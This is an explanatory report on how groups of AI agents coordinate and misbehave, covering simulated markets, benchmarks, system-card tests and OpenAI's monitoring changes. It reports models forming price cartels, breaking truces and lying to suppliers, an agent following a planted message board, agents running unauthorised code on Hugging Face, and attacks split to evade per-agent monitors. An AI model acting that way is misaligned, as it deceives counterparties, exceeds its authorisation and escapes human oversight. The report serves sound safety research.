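The company Andon Labs tests agents in a more detailed market. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's single-agent test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the agent starts with $500, uses 60 to 100 million tokens and is scored only on its final bank balance.

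Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in competition at the same location. They can email, pay and trade with one another. Each agent knows that its rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which models the rivals run on. The Arena measures how much money an agent makes against competitors, and the logs show how the agent makes it.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in a simulation, raising the price of bottled water to $3. The model also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals while GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later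 considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. After Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

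Colluding didn't make Fable 5 a winner. It finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which had refused every offer.

In a July 2026 round, the agents also broke their agreements. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three competitors were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, as the Bertrand model predicts. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

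TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. These agents reached agreements easily but often didn't keep them. That limits the harm to customers, who pay less when cartel members break their agreements.

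### How much training explains

Anthropic traced some of this behaviour to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

Anderson writes that lying, cartels, threats and refused refunds then disappeared from the Arena. Andon Labs' own account, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), is less favourable. It found no deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case the model joined a pricing agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

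The collusion continued without the training, so the training explains the deception better than the collusion. Even for deception, the public evidence is a comparison between two models that may differ in other ways. Fable 5, a later model, also lied to a supplier about a competing offer. Anthropic's explanation would apply to that case only if Fable 5 had received similar training.

Removing the training also made the model easier to cheat. Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 towards a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Mowshowitz argues that a model has to learn how deception works without practising it. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their current goals more tightly and become harder for people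 to correct.

### One scout who lies

Anthropic tested gullibility more directly. An agent that couldn't observe the situation itself had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One of the scouts lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar. For example, if two scouts report that traffic on a road is moving quickly and a third says it has stopped, the third is probably lying, and the agent should be wary of its later reports. Anthropic compared each model with a policy that trusted every report and with one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it.

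Newer models came closer to the better policy. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing between the two routes would give about 50%.

These scouts are easier to catch than a skilled deceiver, who might tell the truth for weeks to build trust and lie only when it mattered. The test also measures one agent's judgement rather than a group's, though it is still relevant to groups that share findings, because each member has to decide whose reports to believe.

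### Evidence spread among four agents

An agent can also fail by giving too little weight to a colleague who is right. Psychologists study this in people using "hidden profile" tasks, in which the evidence that everyone has points to the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows about a different one. Every agent sees three strengths for A and one for B, although together the group knows of three for A and four for B.

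Anthropic gave tasks of this type to groups of four agents, which had to make decisions about hiring, investment or buying property. The agents discussed the evidence and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, Anthropic counted how often the better option won a majority:

| Arrangement | Better option chosen |
|---|---|
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents on any of the other models | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |
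| One agent with all the facts | Close to 100% |

The single agent's result shows that the models could weigh the evidence once they had all of it. The groups did worse because agents didn't share decisive facts, or because the others heard those facts and didn't change their conclusions. Human groups fail in both ways. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and those with other information either don't mention it or don't argue for it once a consensus has formed.

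Researchers can't separate the two causes using the voting figures, but they could by checking whether every decisive fact came up in discussion before the vote. If agents never mentioned the facts, asking each one to list everything it knows before anyone states a preference might solve most of the problem. If agents mentioned the facts but the others ignored them, the problem would be partly in how agents revise their opinions.

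The single agent's score is also an upper limit rather than an independent baseline, because that agent had more information than any member of the group. A suitable baseline would be four agents that vote without talking. The task is designed so that they would nearly always choose wrongly, which means even the groups that scored 17% may have gained something from discussion.

The lying scout and the hidden profile need opposite corrections. An agent that becomes more suspicious will catch more liars but will also dismiss more colleagues who know something important. Anthropic points out that people handle this through institutions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Sellers who mislead buyers lose their reputation. Agents that meet once and have no memory of each other have no comparable institutions.

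### From simulated markets to real ones

Agents in the pricing game coordinated using only a public list of prices, while most groups in the hidden-profile test failed even though their members could talk to each other and all wanted the same thing. A price is a single number that every seller can see and understand, but an agent with a decisive fact has to realise that the others don't know it. Agents may find it easier to share information when someone asks for it. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked whether anyone had credentials for the site, and another later found and posted some. Agents in a hidden-profile task are less likely to get such a request, because nobody knows there is anything to ask for.

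If this pattern holds elsewhere, groups running on most current models will be better at harmful projects where every member can see what to do than at those that require combining scattered knowledge. Mythos 5's 85% suggests that this limitation may not last.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how often agents would fix prices in real markets. Agents in the Arena often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 considered not paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". The Arena's instructions also tell agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. Mowshowitz compares lying there to lying in the board game Diplomacy, where deception is part of the game. He thinks an agent that maximises profit in such a test is behaving reasonably, though he accepts there are reasons to prefer one that refuses.

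The simulated markets are also unusually simple. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest product, and the sellers in Anthropic's game all had the same costs. Real sellers differ in costs, quality and location, which makes it harder to agree on a price and to notice when someone cheats. New competitors can enter a real market when prices rise, and companies that fix prices risk prosecution. Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

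Good behaviour in other tests doesn't rule this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of its behaviour, but in Andon Labs' runs it broke more truces than either of its rivals.

Price matching without messages is the finding most likely to matter in practice, because many real sellers can see their competitors' published prices. US law generally forbids agreements to fix prices but allows a seller to follow a rival's public price independently. If pricing agents can keep prices high this way, customers could pay as much as they would under a cartel, with no agreement for a regulator to find. Economists could look for this effect by comparing prices in similar local markets before and after sellers start using agents. Using real market data would also avoid the problem of agents recognising a test.

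## Controlled comparisons of groups and single agents

Few of the cases so far include a fair comparison with agents that worked alone or could not communicate. Some researchers have made such comparisons by keeping the model or computing budget fixed and changing how the agents work together. Their tasks are simpler than attacking Hugging Face or proving a theorem, but the results give a clearer idea of what a group adds.

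### A survival game for three agents

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) measures coordination in ALEM, a computer game with nine levels. Three agents, playing as a forager, a miner and a warrior, gather wood, mine ore, make tools and fight monsters. As a team, they can reach 93 achievements, 27 of which reward joint work. Each achievement counts once, whichever agent reaches it.

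Some targets, such as a vein of iron, need two or three agents to act on the same turn. An agent acting alone gets nothing from the strictest of these targets and misses a bonus on the others. Other jobs are handovers, which one agent starts and another must finish within a few turns. The software picks new targets and requirements for each game, so agents can't rely on a memorised pattern.

The parameter α controls how hard coordination is. An agent that attempts another role's work succeeds with probability 1 − α. Raising α also shortens the time for handovers and increases the number of targets that need all three agents. On the Easy setting (α = 0.3), agents have 9 to 17 turns for a handover and succeed at another role's work 70% of the time. On Hard (α = 0.9), they have 3 to 6 turns and succeed 10% of the time. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same.

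Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies. On every turn, an agent reads a description of its surroundings, its last eight turns, its teammates' messages and its own notes, then picks an action. The models had no training on the game. For comparison, the researchers trained teams for a billion steps with each of four reinforcement learning methods. These are some of the scores on Hard, as percentages of the maximum:

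| Team | Ordinary achievements | Joint achievements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best reinforcement learning team | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of ALEM's creators | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The human players earned their score in one two-hour session, completing only 455 of the game's 10,000 turns. The language models averaged about 6% at every difficulty. Tessera and colleagues think most of the models coordinate too little for a higher α to make much difference.

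### Is coordination a separate skill?

GPT-5.4 had the second-best score for ordinary achievements but did worse on joint ones than Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, by a margin too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-5.4's agents also traded resources more often than Gemini's, so they helped one another but rarely managed to carry out a shared plan. Tessera and colleagues conclude that coordination limits current agents separately from their skill at the game.

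That conclusion depends heavily on GPT-5.4. The correlation between the two scores on Hard is about 0.7 across all 13 models, and it rises above 0.9 without GPT-5.4. Models that are good at the game are therefore usually good at coordinating in it too.

Better evidence comes from removing parts of the agents' set-up one at a time. Tessera and colleagues did this on Hard with two models:

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemma 4 31B, joint | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary |
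|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their joint score, but their ordinary scores changed little. This suggests that coordination is not just general skill, because otherwise the two scores should have fallen together. The team without messages is close to a baseline of independent agents, although its agents still shared a world and did not use tokens on messages. Measured against this team, the coordination gain for joint achievements is about 3.3 for Gemini and 2.3 for Gemma, compared with about 1.2 and 0.9 for ordinary achievements.

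Private notes seemed to help only Gemini, and even that effect is uncertain because each condition had only ten games. Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan 69% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemma. Gemma's notes mostly repeated facts it would see again on the next turn.

Agents that could exchange messages still did poorly when they lacked the right information. Gemma agents given the ordinary rules but no explanation of joint tasks scored 0.7% on joint achievements. They scored 8.8% when they also received the explanation and prompts during play about which targets needed several agents. The groups that failed the hidden-profile tests had a similar problem, since nobody told the agents that their colleagues lacked a decisive fact.

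Tessera and colleagues also compared a lone Gemma agent with teams in the same world. The lone agent reached 12.8% of the ordinary achievements. Three agents with no joint tasks or special roles reached 11.4%, so there is no sign that the extra agents helped. In the full game on Hard, the team reached 7.3%. Some of the drop from 11.4% to 7.3% would occur even with perfect teammates, because the full game requires agents to meet at targets that one agent could otherwise have used alone.

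### One agent against four kinds of group

A game designed around joint action can't show how often ordinary work benefits from a group. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

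They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, usually of three agents. In one kind, agents worked independently and the software simply joined their answers together. In another, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. The agents in a third kind debated as equals, and a hybrid added some direct discussion to the orchestrator's control. The table gives average success rates for three of these arrangements:

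| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator | Orchestrated group compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | −19% |
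| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | −50% |

Debating groups did slightly better than one agent on web research (+9%) and office work (+6%). Across all groups and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The software and command-line figures are the least certain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks of each kind.

The logs help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings and a third could examine operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A lone agent had to do all this in sequence and often didn't search widely enough. To craft an item in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. In a group, the orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, even though the recipe took only a moment to find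 and every agent could already see the inventory.

Communication accounts for only part of the gain on the financial tasks. The independent agents' success rate was already about 20 percentage points above the single agent's, and the orchestrator added another 8, so the coordination gain is only about 1.15. For the Minecraft tasks it is about 1.7, although one agent did far better than either group. A high coordination gain shows that communication helped a group, but a single agent may still do better.

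Even these gains may overstate the benefit of communication, because nobody chose the best of the independent agents' answers. For software repair, a program could have tested all three answers and kept one that passed.

### Unequal budgets and a doubtful error figure

Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, but other parts of their account conflict with this. A lone agent could take at most 10 steps, while three subagents with an orchestrator could take up to 45 in total, with three steps each in up to five rounds. On average, the lone agent took 7.2 turns and the orchestrated group took 27.7. The reported successes per token also imply that the group used about three times as many tokens per task as the lone agent.

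If the groups did have more computing power, their losses are more striking. Their success in financial analysis is less striking, because a single agent with 45 steps might have found much of what the group found. Kim and colleagues also say they gave single agents more rounds to compensate, which doesn't fit the limit of 10.

Kim and colleagues' most dramatic figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. They derived this figure from the logs as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so it doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, they put the groups' error rate at only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

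The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents can't pass mistakes to one another, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. Error amplification had no clear effect on success once their statistical model controlled for other factors (p = 0.66). The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that checking answers before combining them helps, but gives little reason to expect errors to multiply rapidly through a group.

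Kim and colleagues are most confident in their finding that groups stop helping once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since a group has less to add when a lone agent already does well. But the number comes from an interaction between single-agent success and group size, and that interaction was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many effects at once. Lone agents also scored well below the threshold on both web research and command-line work, yet the orchestrator didn't help with either.

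Kim and colleagues tried to predict which arrangement would work best. Their predictive model was right for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but it had been fitted to other results from the same sets of tasks. It was much worse at predicting success rates for a whole set that had been left out. For three newer AI models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid would win, but another group did better each time. Results in one domain are therefore a weak guide to how well a group will do in another.

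### How groups fail

Finding out why groups fail requires reading logs of what the agents did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,642 logs from seven publicly available systems, which failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts studied 150 of the logs and identified 14 types of failure. A language model that had matched human labels 94% of the time in a test then labelled all the logs.

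Cemri and colleagues grouped the failure types under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking. The most common design failures were repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that a task was complete (12.4%) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%). In an example of misalignment, one agent had the required username format but didn't send it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the group kept failing to log in.

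Changing a group's rules can prevent some failures. In one simulated software company, an agent in a junior role was ending discussions without the chief executive agent's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%.

A lone agent can also repeat steps or fail to notice that it has finished, and the collection contains no lone agents for comparison, so the percentages can't show how many failures resulted from working in a group. They are also dated, because the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

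Later studies support the broad categories more than the exact percentages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts misalignment at 32.3% of failures in its own logs, but its figures for two other failure types are identical to Cemri and colleagues', so it is doubtful as a replication. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in different ways, and that AI judges given the same definitions can disagree about the cause of a failure.

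In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities in several arrangements. In one case, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents trusted evidence that earlier ones had never properly established. Both fit the categories, but a third case, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, didn't fit any single one. Other researchers now try to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most of their methods use logs without accounting for which agents could communicate with each other, which could make it harder to trace a mistake to its source.

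### Which tasks suit a group

Groups do best on work that splits into parts which agents can finish without consulting one another. Financial analysis splits this way, and most of the files in the port of Bun could be handled independently. The parts also have to be large enough to be worth delegating. Looking up a Minecraft recipe can be done separately, but explaining the job to another agent takes longer than doing it.

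A task whose steps come in a fixed order can still suit a group. If each step requires an uncertain search, many agents can search at once and share the answer, as in the example of three successive discoveries. The crafting tasks involved hardly any searching, so extra agents had nothing useful to try.

It helps if answers are easy to check, because a group produces more of them than a single agent, including more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues report that groups whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a lone agent. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where other agents could verify the numbers. If checking is slow or unreliable, the group may use its extra tokens on mistakes.

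Work with a lot of shared state favours a single agent. Shared state is anything that one agent can change and another depends on, such as a line of code or a position in a game. A lone agent knows about its own changes, whereas a group has to keep every member informed. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents editing the same code satisfied both users far less often than one agent that saw both requests.

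Agents find shared state harder to manage when timing matters. In ALEM, they did better at handovers than at actions they had to take on the same turn. Gemini earned only 18% of the available reward on the strictest simultaneous tasks, and no other language model earned more than 9%. On construction, which also requires agents to gather materials and meet at a site, Gemini earned 7% and the others at most 2%.

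Kim and colleagues add that groups are poorly suited to tasks with many tools, because agents use up their budget on coordination. Their own averages do little to support this. Groups with an orchestrator did almost as well as one agent on office work, which involved 16 tools, but 19% worse on command-line work, which involved two.

These features suggest that groups could be suited to harmful tasks such as stealing data from many separate targets or searching for flaws that an agent can quickly confirm. An operation that requires several agents to act at exactly the right moment should be harder for a group, at least with the models tested so far.

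### Are groups a new way to use computing power?

Developers already use more computing power to improve performance by training larger models and by letting a model reason for longer. If adding agents were a third way, performance should keep rising with group size, and should rise more than it would if one agent or several independent agents used the same number of tokens.

The evidence on groups of fewer than ten agents is mostly discouraging. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. Total token use rose with every agent added, while the gains in efficiency shrank.

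Kim and colleagues estimate that a group of *n* agents takes about 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns, so increasing a group from 5 agents to 10 triples the number of turns, from about 51 to 157. They infer that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent's reasoning once a group has more than three or four members.

That limit probably applies only to groups that communicate as much as the ones used to fit the formula. Those groups had at most four agents, and many debated or reported back in every round. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent few messages relative to how much they wrote, so a group of 10,000 could still use most of its budget for mathematics.

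Other results favour the scaling claim. In Park and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar computer games, independent agents needed almost five times as many tokens to match a communicating team. Newer models may also benefit more from working in groups than those in Kim and colleagues' main experiment. On web research, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best group, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% to 48%. Picking the best of four groups after seeing the results exaggerates all three gains.

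Adding agents is therefore a way to use computing power on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't support a general law like the one linking larger models to better performance. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, using a more capable model reliably raised success, while the number of agents had no clear effect by itself. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) similarly distinguishes adding agents or roles from giving agents new abilities, and suggests judging a larger group by its performance relative to the resources it uses.

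A direct test of the scaling claim would give increasing budgets to one long-running agent, to independent agents with a program that selects their best answer, and to a communicating group. The claim would hold for any task on which the group kept improving after the other two had levelled off. None of these studies includes all three at several budgets.

### Switching the store and the memory on and off

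Tessera and colleagues removed messages and notes separately, so their results can't show whether the two help more in combination. The combination matters because agents can continue the work of an agent they never interacted with only if they can read what others wrote and the writing outlasts its author. Testing every combination of a shared store and lasting memory would measure the joint effect.

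Every condition would use the same model, tasks, number of agents and total tokens, including the tokens agents spend on reading and writing posts. The agents would work in several rounds and start each one with an empty context window. With only the store, agents could read one another's posts, but the experimenter would erase the posts after each round. With only memory, each agent would keep private notes from round to round. With both, the posts would remain for agents in later rounds.

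Suppose the groups had these success rates, which are invented:

| | No lasting memory | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared store** | 20% | 24% |
| **Shared store** | 30% | 46% |

The store alone raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, and memory alone raises it to 24%. A group with both succeeds 46% of the time, compared with the 34% expected if the two effects simply added up, so the interaction is 12 percentage points. The store adds 22 points when agents have memory but only 10 when they don't. A safety test that added the store and memory only one at a time would miss nearly half of the combined improvement of 26 points.

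An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the uncertainty of four success rates. With 100 group runs per condition, its standard error would be about 9 points, so an estimate of 12 points could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size at the usual 5% level, the experimenter would need about 440 runs per condition, or about 1,760 in total. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce that number. The experimenter would also need to test a lone agent with memory and the full budget.

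Roles could be a third factor, which would double the number of conditions to eight. The experimenter would assign each agent a kind of work in half of them and let the agents choose in the other half. Suppose the interaction between store and memory were 12 points with free roles but only 3 with fixed ones. That difference would suggest that agents used the lasting store largely to work out a division of labour, which fixed roles had already provided. The experimenter could check the logs to see whether the agents with free roles had specialised.

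A poor assignment of roles could distort this comparison. In an ALEM team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models, the joint score was 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the researchers rotated the roles and made Gemini the miner. The experimenter should therefore try several assignments, especially if the agents run on different models.

To measure transfer, researchers would repeat the whole experiment in a second domain, for example software repair followed by mathematical proofs. They should choose tasks on which groups with neither store nor memory succeed about 20% of the time in both domains, which leaves equal room to improve. The tasks should also be similar in how easily agents can divide and check the work. Otherwise, a difference in results between the domains might reflect the tasks rather than the agents' ability to coordinate.

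If the interaction were 12 points in software and close to zero in mathematics, the ability might not have transferred. But even with 440 runs per condition in each domain, the margin of error on the difference between the two interactions would be about 12 points either way. Testing several models would provide more evidence. If the models with the largest interaction in software also had the largest in mathematics, the ability would probably be a general property of the models rather than specific to one kind of task.

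## How developers and governments assess groups of agents

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model. The card describes how they tested the model's abilities and safety. Most of these tests involve one agent at a time. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only test of several agents together in any system card, apart from some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

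Anderson was nearly right, but Anthropic had already reported in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 that a group of agents scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent. Its card for Opus 4.5 included an earlier search test, in which Opus gained about 12 points by handing searches to subagents running on a cheaper model. These tests measure how useful a group is. Anderson's wider complaint was that developers don't measure what groups are capable of or inclined to do, and the older cards contain little evidence about groups' dangerous capabilities or inclinations.

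### Group tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in two arrangements. In the first, five or ten agents worked as peers, with one of them leading the team. They all saw the whole task and could message one another. In the second, a lead agent chose how many subagents to create. The subagents saw only the lead's instructions, but they could message any other agent and stayed available for more work.

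On BrowseComp, the ten-agent team scored 93.6% and the best single agent scored 90.5%, so the team made about a third fewer errors. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, and doubling the team to ten raised this to only 5.9 times.

Ten agents limited to 1 million tokens each have the same total limit as one agent limited to 10 million, but Anthropic says that groups reach a given score faster and at a higher cost. It does not report a baseline of ten agents searching separately, so some of the 3.1 points may come from having ten tries.

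The other benchmark, ProgramBench, asks agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Across 166 tasks, a team of five agents reached an average pass rate of 60% on hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. The lead agent with subagents was slower than the team but had the highest final score. Anthropic attributes the time saved to working in parallel and using more tokens, which fits what Lyu and colleagues found on similar tasks.

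These results appear among the model's general capabilities. Anthropic's process for assessing catastrophic risks starts with tests of individual models.

### A message board with planted instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out eight days after Anderson's post and addresses part of his complaint. It describes two new tests of whether agents contact other agents without being asked.

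In one test, OpenAI gave agents very difficult ExploitGym tasks, like those that led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked their reasoning for signs that they were considering contacting other agents. In the other, an agent had to complete a browsing task without internet access but could reach a simulated message board. Messages on the board urged it, for example, to disclose private information or approve illicit access.

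| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Considered whether other agents were present and reachable | 43% | under 4% |
| Engaged with the planted message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but an agent in a large group could still make contact. OpenAI says Astra "arguably attempted" to do so in 0.2% of the ExploitGym runs. At that rate, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would try. Whether a message board would then grow depends on how other agents respond, and Astra engaged with the planted message board in about a quarter of runs.

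No live agents were using the planted board, so the test measures only whether one agent engages with it. It doesn't show what a group would do once several agents had. OpenAI also says neither test covers agents contacting other agents that work for the same user in Codex, a behaviour it noticed in internal testing.

Astra may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work at OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had fewer serious violations when OpenAI excluded those cases, which suggests that the improvement in that simulation is at least partly real.

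### How a threshold for one model can miss a group

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, so it filters dangerous requests to the model and protects the model's weights against theft.

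OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability is called Critical. OpenAI says Astra reached it because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards even when only its own staff use the model.

Neither definition excludes groups of agents. A well-resourced team could run a hundred copies of a model, and the "right tools" for hacking could include a way for agents to message each other. The weakness is in how developers measure whether a model meets either definition.

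Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 50% chance of completing a simulated break-in, and a single agent succeeds 10% of the time. If seven agents each try without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%, which is above the threshold. The developer could correct for this by stating how many attempts the threshold allows. That wouldn't correct for communication, because a group that shares partial results may succeed far more often than the same number of agents working independently.

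Safeguards can also fail for a group even when they work for each member. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, subagents carried out small tasks that each looked harmless. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents individually fails against attacks divided up like this. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when every member accepts it.

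An average failure rate also doesn't show whether agents fail independently or together, a difference Anderson thinks developers underestimate. Suppose each of 1,000 agents misbehaves on 0.1% of days. If their failures are independent, one agent misbehaves per day on average. If all the failures have a common cause, such as a misleading file that every agent reads, all 1,000 agents misbehave together on one day in 1,000 and none misbehave on the other days. Testing one agent would give a rate of 0.1% in both cases, though the second could be far more dangerous.

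Anderson acknowledges that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discussed this kind of misbehaviour, which depends on an agent's situation. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change was a judgement about the whole body of evidence, since no threshold for groups of agents existed.

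### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of why the company wants its models to be more careful about whom they trust. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

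OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other environments require a model to stay within its original task and permissions after it encounters exposed passwords, new tools or persuasive fellow agents. This is harder because OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate, so an agent has to work out who may give it instructions, and about what.

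OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. A model can earn reward for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This directly addresses models' refusal to stop, provided they can't earn the same reward by calling a difficult task impossible.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring of all tool use, and it has extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra. Models in this class must also pass an alignment test before staff can use them, and their use is then restricted for a period.

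For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is quick for people, but the agents in Google DeepMind's experiment took less time than that to cheat on all their remaining conjectures. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring knowing about that incident, and a different kind of attack would be a harder test. Anderson adds that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring methods follow agents individually, so wider coverage alone may not reveal a plan spread across many of them.

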